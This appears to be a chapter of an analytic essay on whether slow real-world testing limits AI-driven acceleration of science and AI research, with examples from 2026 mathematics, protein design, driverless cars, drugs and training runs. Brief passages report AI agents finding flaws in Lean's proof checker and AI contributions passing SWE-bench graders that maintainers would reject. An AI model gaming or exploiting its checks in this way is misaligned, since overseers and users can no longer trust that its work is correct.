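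The same supplement cites the Human Genome Project to show that people can improve slow methods while using them. The project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better equipment. But the project still took 13 years, partly because the better methods took years to develop.

### A search among 1,024 hypotheses

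A small example shows how much these methods can save. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 hypotheses is true, and researchers can run tests that correctly answer any yes-or-no question about them. Each round of testing takes five years.

| Method | Tests needed at most | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one hypothesis at a time | 1,023 | 1,023 | 5,115 years |
| Rule out half in each round | 10 | 10 | 50 years |
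| Run ten well-chosen tests side by side | 10 | 1 | 5 years |

The first method needs 1,023 tests rather than 1,024 because if all the other hypotheses are ruled out, the last must be true. The second reduces the number of hypotheses to 512, then 256, and so on down to one. For the third, the researchers number the hypotheses from 0 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits. Each test checks whether a different digit of the true hypothesis's number is a 1. No test depends on the result of another, so the researchers can run all ten at once.

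Good design has made the search a thousand times faster, a much larger gain than Kelly's essay suggests. But the search will still take at least five years if the researchers need even one test of this kind. Old data may not shorten this minimum. If earlier experiments had settled three of the ten digits, the researchers would need only seven tests, but those would still take five years. To go faster, they would need data that settled all ten digits, a trustworthy simulation, or a stand-in that gave results sooner.

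Real tests also make mistakes. If each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, all ten will be right with a probability of only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the researchers will pick the wrong hypothesis about two times in three. They could run seven copies of each test and accept the majority answer, which raises the chance of getting all ten digits right to about 97%. A better design could manage with fewer than 70 tests, but not with fewer than about 19 if the answer has to be reliable. The information from one such test, in bits, is at most

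1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53

and the researchers need ten bits to pick one hypothesis out of 1,024. They could still run all the copies at once, so this kind of noise makes the search more expensive but no slower.

The calculation assumes that the copies make errors independently, which is not true if they share a flawed procedure. For this reason, repeating the early attempts to grow the ulcer bacterium more times would probably have achieved little.

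A more serious problem arises if the truth is not on the list. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible patterns, and each one matches a listed hypothesis, so some hypothesis will always fit the results, even when all of them are wrong. Five more tests, run at the same time, would usually expose the error, because the listed hypotheses would predict only 1,024 of the 32,768 possible patterns. If the true explanation gives answers unrelated to the list, they have only a one in 32 chance of matching a listed hypothesis.

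After such a surprise, the researchers have to think of a new hypothesis and test it, which takes another five years. Three surprises would bring the total to at least twenty years. Better thinkers could reduce the number of surprises by listing more hypotheses at the start. This would add few tests, since twenty are enough to distinguish more than a million hypotheses, and they would still take only one round. The number of rounds therefore depends largely on how well the researchers can imagine what they might find.

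In the most extreme forecasts of AI progress, capabilities grow without limit within a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can happen only if the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. Even a short unavoidable test in every round would therefore rule it out, though progress could still be very fast.

### Amodei's middle position

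Amodei lists several limits that could hold back even a very intelligent AI, from the speed of the outside world to the laws of physics, and some are firmer than others. He expects a well-behaved AI to respect people's habits and the legal rules for drug trials even when they are inefficient. No AI could break the laws of physics, which set a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. He thinks the limits on his list would matter most at first, and that AI could find ways around some of them over time, for instance by developing experiments on cells to replace slower ones on animals.

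Amodei estimates that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He argues that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than once, and many could have come years earlier. He takes this as a sign that the discoveries depend more on skill than on long experiments, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often.

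Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one. Both mean going about a hundred times faster, but one year leaves less time for experiments that must be done in sequence. Suppose a discovery needs four experiments in a row and each takes six months. A million AI researchers could work on hundreds of such discoveries at once and finish them all in two years, but they could not finish any of them in one. Amodei expects that experiments will have to be repeated some minimum number of times, each with its own delay, to learn things that nobody can work out by logic.

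He presents these figures as guesses, and they depend heavily on his own experience as a biologist. Repeated discoveries by the same people are also weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because a scientist who has made one famous discovery gets better students and equipment, which makes a second more likely.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought the estimate was too cautious. One asked how anybody could be confident that there was no way around these limits, when AI would put far more thought into them than our whole civilisation has. Another expected robots to speed up laboratory work at least tenfold by replacing human hands. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter but thinks the extra intelligence will add less and less. Robots would help a great deal where people are the bottleneck, but they would not make cells divide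 faster, so this objection is a better reason to revise the estimate than to reject a minimum time.

### Learning skills that take years to test

AI systems face a similar problem when they learn a skill. A model can often test a program it wrote within seconds, but it can't find out that quickly whether a decision will be good for a company over the next ten years. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, asks how anyone could train an AI to run a company successfully for decades when people can't predict how to do it.

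Reed (2026) gives the sharpest version of this worry in *The Goodhart Singularity*, whose title refers to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without becoming much more capable outside. He notes that human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI contributions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. If scores can mislead in programming, where feedback is quick, they could mislead much more in business or politics.

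Reed argues that AI companies lack the data to do better. The internet is full of advice about negotiating and managing, but contains few step-by-step records of people doing either. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not solve this, because many tasks have no examples. Simulation would not solve it either, because part of what a business needs to know is how customers will react to something they have never seen, and nobody can know that until somebody offers the product.

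Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills through slow and expensive use in the real economy. Reed's argument about customers is convincing, but it also applies to human managers, who enter new markets without this information and learn from what happens. An AI system that could do the same wouldn't need the data in advance, although it would still have to wait for customers to respond.

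Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the best reply in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It accepts that today's systems need far too many examples, but expects AI researchers to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A company could then collect enough data on most jobs in a few months. Forethought also distinguishes a trained system from the method that trained it. A system trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method behind AlphaZero produced champions at both games. So a method discovered on digital tasks might also work well on physical ones.

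Transformer illustrates the possible gain by comparing a teenager, who needs about twenty hours of practice to learn to drive, with Waymo's cars, which needed vastly more. The comparison overstates the gap, because the teenager has also spent sixteen years watching how people and objects move. People still prove that a mind can learn from much less data than current AI needs, but that doesn't mean AI researchers will find such a method soon. Reed doubts that these researchers could even recognise the best method without a wide range of real problems to try it on. Forethought answers that they would have some real tasks for checking their work.

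Learning from fewer examples also doesn't shorten the time each example takes. If a manager's decision takes five years to show its full effect, a system that needs only one example still has to wait five years for it. The ways to save testing time help here, but each has a weakness. Old company records are plentiful, but often leave out the reasons for a decision. An owner could let AI run a thousand small firms at once, but that would be expensive. Quarterly profit is a faster measure, but managers already know how to raise it at the expense of later years. However, much of a manager's work gets quick feedback, and shareholders hire human chief executives without waiting for the results of a decade-long trial. An AI system could be useful in the job long before anyone had tested it that thoroughly.

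Forethought expects data problems to slow down AI research itself. Current models understand today's techniques largely because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them. When AI systems invent a new technique, no such material will exist, so they will understand it less well until they have produced some. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It also expects good training data to become harder to make once AI is better than the human experts who now supply much of it.

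Forethought thinks neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each step still takes half as long as the one before. This reasoning holds for delays that shrink along with the steps, but not for fixed ones. If every improvement also needs a six-month test in the outside world, the original steps take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no later step can take less than six.

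How often AI research needs such a test therefore matters. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) that self-improving systems would need exhaustive testing in real-world settings. Progress doesn't require that much. A developer only needs to know whether the new system is better than the old one at the work it will do next. If that work is AI research, the developer can test the system in-house.

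*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. AI systems can quickly test changes to their own software and see which ones speed up their progress, while advances in a field such as biology may depend on slower and less reliable feedback from the world. Reed accepts that programming is an exception to his argument, because AI companies can learn from their own programming. But he told Transformer that AI research also involves skills that take long experience, such as judging which ideas are promising and running enormous computing centres. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, it would take months to collect enough data to start learning from it, and the first attempt would fail.

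Money can shorten some of these delays. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a shortage of data can break the cycle in which AI improves AI, but that higher output can pay for collecting more data. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for them, told Transformer that there are only so many top experts to hire and that rushing the work produces poor material. A larger budget can pay for more experts and for running more tests at the same time, but it can't shorten a test that has to run for five years.

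## Progress with AI in fields with fast and slow tests

If waiting for results sets the pace of discovery, AI should have sped up research most in fields where people can check results immediately, and least where checking takes years. Until the middle of 2026 there was little progress to compare. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed a collection of preprints and found few signs that science as a whole was moving faster. Papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before late 2022, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer. The number of papers was growing fastest in AI itself. Mathematics looked very different within a few months.

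### Mathematics

A computer can check a proof quickly, but only after somebody has written it in a formal language that the computer can process. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal-sized balls cannot be packed more densely than in a grocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and ended up 99% certain. Hales's project to check it by computer ran from January 2003 to August 2014, and most of that time went into rewriting the proof in a formal language.

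AI systems can now do much of the rewriting. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, other than the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians use the zeta function to study how prime numbers are distributed.

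The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Compiling it took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The final checks were much faster, taking 27 minutes and 42 seconds with one independent checking program and 3 minutes and 15 seconds with another (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

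They had first answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions were whether the Lean version of the problem matches the real one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it could be exploiting a flaw in Lean. Computers can do most of this work, but answering the first question takes a person who understands the mathematics. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already checked the Lean statement, which was part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib.

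Most problems don't have that advantage. By 6 October OpenAI had published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Estimates of the share that came with Lean code range from about a third to 45%, depending on whether people counted problems or papers. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) lists another 14 that needed repairs, but describes this as normal in advanced mathematics. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run his tests on the OpenAI results.

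A fast check also has to withstand attempts to cheat it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents are good at finding flaws in Lean's checking program, so Lean's developers have added several independent checkers. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of how much mathematics has sped up. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and records when mathematicians or AI systems resolved them. They resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

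An older estimate gives a sense of the size of the change. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that conjectures listed on Wikipedia had a half-life of about 100 years. By the same formula as for the survival of companies, a list of 100 problems would lose about 0.35 of a problem in six months at that rate. Losing 32 in that time implies a half-life of

h = 0.5 / log₂(100/68) ≈ 0.9 years

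This comparison is rough, because the two lists differ and AI Impacts warns that several biases affect its figure. The new rate may not last, since the remaining problems are probably harder. Mentions also measure how famous a problem is, rather than how difficult or important it is.

Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying a huge number of cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October results.

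Even in mathematics, checking took little of the time spent on the Riemann hypothesis, so faster thinking could shorten nearly the whole job. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports Alpöge's own timeline, which runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished argument on 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

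The later parts of the revision cycle are moving more slowly. Mathematicians will probably take years to work out exactly what the October papers achieved, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. Anthropic has since cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, but no mathematician had read all of that version when it was posted. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. These delays don't stop an AI system from using the theorem now, but they do slow down people who want to learn from the proof and decide what to ask next.

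### Software and security

Some software work has checks as quick as Lean's. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs. They write a piece of code, compile it and compare the result with the original. The comparison takes seconds, but rebuilding a game used to take teams of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AI was doing so much of this work that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced it would close. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) also attributes AI's success to the automatic comparison with the original.

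This is an unusually easy case for AI because the right answer already exists. A developer designing a new game has no finished program to compare it with. Hobbyists also used AI that autumn to write copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, which mostly worked, but not completely. An office program has thousands of functions, and someone has to try them to find out which ones fail.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for faster progress in three areas where results can be checked fairly quickly. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, plots public records of discoveries over time to show changes in pace. By August, people were finding security flaws much faster. Mathematical discovery had sped up somewhat, although this was harder to measure. The pace of optimisations, which make a known procedure faster or less resource-intensive,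 had not changed dramatically.

The result for optimisations counts against the idea that testing time decides everything. A programmer can often check an optimisation by timing the old and new versions, yet AI did not produce many. Perhaps people had already found most of the easy improvements. Security researchers, by contrast, had a vast amount of old code that nobody had examined carefully. METR's note also predates the autumn's results in mathematics and includes only public discoveries. Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that AI companies have made other discoveries and kept them secret, which would matter most for optimisations that make AI itself cheaper.

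### Proteins

Testing whether a new protein binds to its target usually takes a few weeks, because a chemist has to make the protein and measure it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could use reasoning and code to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose which ones to make. In the laboratory, the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, and OpenAI put the overall success rate at 11% (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

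A rate of 11% may sound low, but it costs little time, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − 0.89ⁿ

which passes 95% at n = 26. A laboratory could therefore expect to find a binding protein in one round of tests. In practice some targets are harder than others, and designs for the same target may all fail for the same reason.

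Specialised models could already design proteins that bind to a target, so the result does not show that protein design has suddenly sped up. Watson, Juergens and colleagues reported a success rate of 19% across five targets in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023). The two studies did not use all the same targets, so nobody can tell from these two numbers which method is better. Binding is also only the first thing a medicine has to do. Researchers still have to test whether the protein does anything useful in a cell, and then whether it is safe in an animal and a person, and each test takes longer than the last.

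### Driverless cars

Developers can test a driving system in simulation within hours, but serious accidents are so rare that proving its safety requires an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how much in *Driving to Safety*. Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile. To be 95% confident that a driverless car does better, its maker needs a number of miles n without a single death such that

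(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ≈ 3/r

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to drive roughly 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A bigger fleet shortens that time in proportion. Waymo, whose cars give more than half a million rides a week, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths because injuries are much more common. But Waymo keeps changing its software, and each large change makes the older miles a less reliable guide to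 the current system.

A good average also did not satisfy the authorities. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars drove into a stretch closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its freeway rides across the country. A developer can miss rare events like these roadworks even in tens of millions of miles. Faster thinking might help to imagine more of them in advance, but the regulator will still want to see how the cars behave.

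### Drugs

Drugs take the longest to test, because people have to take them and doctors have to wait for the effect. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually determines whether regulators approve a drug. AI had helped the company choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

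The table compares the drug's history with typical durations. Paul and colleagues' *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010) gives the usual times for the stages before human trials. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), from the industry group BIO, gives them from Phase 1 (the first safety trials in people) onwards. The drug's dates come from Insilico.

| Step | Usual time (years) | Rentosertib (years) |
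|---|---|---|
| From work on a target to a drug candidate | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| From candidate to start of Phase 1 | 1 | About 1 |
| From start of Phase 1 to start of Phase 3 | 5.9 | About 4.6 |
| From start of Phase 3 to approval | 4.6 | 3 to 4 (expected) |
| Total | 16 | 10 to 11 |

The step that is mostly thinking, computing and laboratory work went three times as fast as usual. The later steps have gained much less, so the whole process would be only about one and a half times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. This is the clearest evidence in this comparison for a testing bottleneck. But it comes from only one drug, which the company has good reason to present as a success, and the averages used for comparison cover many kinds of diseases.

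Waiting for patients to respond took up only part of the time after Phase 1 began. In the Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the result in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* in June 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on the placebo lost 20. Phase 3 began 15 months later. A company needs money, trial sites and permission before starting a large trial, and some of that delay might be easier to shorten than the trial itself.

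### Other differences between the fields

AI has brought smaller gains in fields where results take longer to check. But mathematics and drug development differ in many other ways, so the checking time may not be the main reason.

The number theorist Andrew Granville offers a different explanation in Standart's *AI реши задача на хилядолетието с награда за 1 милион долара*. He says mathematics is easy for AI because people can tell a computer exactly what the goal is, which they cannot do for a beautiful poem. The difficulty with poetry is that readers disagree about the result, not that the test is slow, since someone can read a haiku in a few seconds.

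Quick, clear checks also help in training AI systems. A model can attempt a million proofs during training and learn from every one that passes, but nobody can give it a million drug trials. Mathematics may therefore have advanced so fast partly because AI became better at it than at biology, and not only because mathematicians wait less for results. If lack of practice holds AI back in slow fields, the learning method that Forethought expects could help a great deal, but it would not remove the wait for each result.

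Differences in equipment and regulation also make the fields harder to compare. A mathematician needs a computer, but a drug company needs laboratories, hospitals and a regulator's permission. AI companies have also used famous open problems in mathematics to show off their models, so mathematics has received attention and computing power that other fields have not. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes much the same argument about physics as Kelly did, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens of AI output without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure fits the argument, but the model could also have failed because the theory was simply too hard for it.

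Comparisons within one field avoid some of these problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems and reported results on 372, of which it considered 63% fully solved. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems, although a computer could have checked a formal proof of any of them. OpenAI did not try very hard. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that most attempts used a single prompt, and that a solution took the equivalent of three hours of computing on average. Still, the other 94% show that AI may not solve a problem quickly even when a proof can be checked quickly. Rentosertib allows a similar comparison for slow tests, because the company, the disease and the molecule stayed the same while the gain shrank from one stage to the next. However, the slow stages were also the most regulated.

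### Where AI research falls

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making better AI. AI research has many fast tests. For example, researchers can try a training method on a small model in minutes. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, relies on such tests. METR's *Notes* include an April 2026 study of how much people and AI agents have each contributed to it.

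But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks or months of training. Other questions have no agreed test, such as whether a line of research is worth following or whether a new model will behave well in situations its developers did not foresee. So some tests in AI research are as fast as Lean's, while others are closer to those for driverless cars. AI research needs no patients, and most experiments need no regulator's permission, but the cost of computers limits how many large tests a company can run at once.

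One of OpenAI's October results shows how the two kinds of test can come apart. Most of the computing in AI consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for two grids with n rows and columns, and the new result brings the exponent down to 2.25. If the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps, it is faster only when

n > C^(4/3)

If C were a million (an invented figure), n would have to exceed 100 million, far more than in any current AI model. Checking the proof by computer doesn't show whether C is small enough for the method to be useful. According to thezvi, nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. To make AI cheaper, researchers would need to find a version that is faster than existing methods on real chips, then check that models trained with it are just as good.

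## How long one cycle of AI improvement takes

The length of an AI improvement cycle depends on the size of the improvement. A few days of extra training can make a finished model better at a task. Training a new leading model takes months, and building factories to make more chips takes years. Developers pursue all three at once, and progress on one can speed up the others.

### From idea to release

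Researchers first try a new training method on a small model. If it helps, they try it at larger scales before the developer risks an expensive training run on it. That main run gives the model most of its knowledge, and further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. The developer then evaluates the model and releases it. Most of the figures below are rough, and few come from developers.

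| Step | Recent duration | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | No reliable figure | Thinking |
| Small experiment | Minutes or more | Writing and debugging code |
| Larger experiment | Up to weeks or months | Computing |
| Main training run | About 3 months or more | Computing |
| Further training | Usually much less than the main run | Preparing data and computing |
| Outside evaluation | 3 working days to about 4 weeks | The time the developer allows |
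| Release | Often weeks or months after training | Safety work and business decisions |

The first steps are the easiest to speed up. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that the time a small experiment takes is mostly spent writing code, which AI now does quickly. AI speeds up large experiments less, because researchers have usually found the bugs at a smaller scale and are mainly waiting for the computers.

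The main training run is the longest step for which there are good estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the 2024 run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. Further training is quicker, but developers can choose how much of it to do. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 partly because using more would have taken longer and competition was strong.

Outside testers often get little time with a model before its release. miclchen compiled the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with help from Claude and checked some by hand. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, while the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious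 risks.

Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. This wait delays customers' access more than it delays the next cycle. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

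Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring an independent evaluation before a company uses a new AI system internally. An evaluation that took twenty business days would add about a third to a three-month cycle and double a one-month cycle.

### Does a training run have to take months?

Three months is not a physical minimum. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The original run took 90 to 100 days. The figure of 23 counts runs done in parallel, so it doesn't show that the data centre could finish a single run in a day or two. Some computations in a run have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips are available.

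Developers have mostly used better chips and methods to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models and found that training runs had become about 40% longer each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because extending them further would not be worthwhile.

The reason is that a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run lasting L years then achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

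L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. This gives

L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years

or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate.

The same formula suggests that faster research would shorten training runs. If algorithms improved at twice the present rate, the longest worthwhile run would last 4.8 months, and at ten times the rate it would last about one month. A developer that trained for longer would finish with an outdated model. The formula doesn't account for new chips or methods added during a run, but it is a reason to expect this delay to shrink as progress accelerates.

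Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a future in which AI does all AI research. In its middle estimate, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, or six times with retraining time included. Retraining matters more in a very aggressive scenario, where it raises the number of doublings from one to two.

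A delay that didn't shrink would be a much tighter limit. In the model that Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses, one improvement leads to R times as much improvement in the next cycle, after allowing for research getting harder. However fast the research itself becomes, a small gain can multiply by at most

R^(1/τ)

a year, where τ is the length of a cycle in years. If R is 2, a gain can double each year with one-year cycles, quadruple with six-month cycles, and grow tenfold with cycles of 0.3 years. Burtsev uses these three lengths in different scenarios, but chose them as plausible values and did not measure them.

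### Most of the computing goes to experiments

The final training run takes a lot of time but a fairly small share of the computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs took 12.3% of such spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

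These shares are based on press reports, stock market filings and guesses about how efficiently each company used its chips. They also measure spending, not time or the number of calculations. OpenAI's computing budget has since grown much larger, to about $50 billion for 2026 according to Epoch AI, so the proportions may have changed.

If experiments still take most of the computing, faster training runs alone would not help much. A company that used 10% of its research computing for final runs could run only 11% more experiments if those runs no longer needed any computing. It would gain more by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) treats this as a separate way for AI to speed up research, because a company with better research taste makes more progress with the same experimental compute.

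### Software, chip design and chip production

Developers can also improve AI by getting more or better chips. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps build more of them. It gives these rough figures for the delay in each loop and for how much faster progress might become when AI first takes over the work.

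| Loop | Main delay | First increase in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to change factories and make a stock of new chips | 2 to 14 times, depending on the AI designer |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Probably the smallest |

People interviewed about chip design estimated that an AI designer working 100 times as fast as a person might double or quadruple the pace of hardware progress over a year, and that a perfect chip design that arrived within two years might make progress 4 to 14 times faster. Hardware progress would speed up much less than design work because factories still have to adopt the design and make the chips.

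Work on software will probably speed up first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies already employ experts who can supply examples of it. Chip production involves a wide range of physical tasks, so companies would probably automate it more gradually. For some time, companies can get more chips for AI by taking them from other uses, but once AI uses them all, further growth requires new factories.

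Forethought called its analysis a rough research note, and its speed-up figures are guesses. The order of the delays is much more certain than their size. Software alone could produce a rapid burst of progress, but if each software improvement required a larger stock of chips, the slowest loop would eventually limit the speed of progress.

### Three imagined companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate how much faster software research would go if AI did all of it. They first consider how badly slower and weaker researchers would do. They imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing but different staff and amounts of time. An H100-year is one Nvidia H100 AI chip running for a year.

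| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Today's mix | World's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has replaced its staff. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in each calendar year.

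Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, roughly five weeks, to match all the algorithmic progress SlowCorp makes in its week. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp looks at least as large as NormalCorp's advantage over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should also make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to fall far behind NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why the two changes differ.

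They allow for several such differences. To offset the difficulty of coordinating large teams, they give AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp but cut SlowCorp's staff only to a fifth of NormalCorp's. If the benefit of extra staff grows with the 0.7 power of their number up to NormalCorp's size and the 0.3 power beyond it, the two changes have effects of about the same size, since 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2. They also concede that a week may be too short to start a project properly. Having a few brilliant researchers may matter more than having many, which would make SlowCorp's losses larger than AutomatedCorp's gains.

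SlowCorp could not finish a normal training run in a week, and AutomatedCorp could in theory use its 50 years for very long runs. Greenblatt and Lifland also tell readers to disregard both effects, so training runs in the comparison take as long on the calendar as they do now. To staff who think 50 times faster than people, a three-month run would seem to last twelve and a half years.

Such waits can make slowing researchers down matter much more than speeding them up. Suppose NormalCorp's researchers spend half of each project thinking and half waiting for computers, and can't do anything else while they wait. If they thought 50 times more slowly, a project would take 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 = 25.5 times as long. If they thought 50 times faster, it would take 0.5/50 + 0.5 = 0.51 of the original time, so they would finish only about twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, it is therefore consistent to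 expect terrible results from SlowCorp and modest gains from AutomatedCorp.

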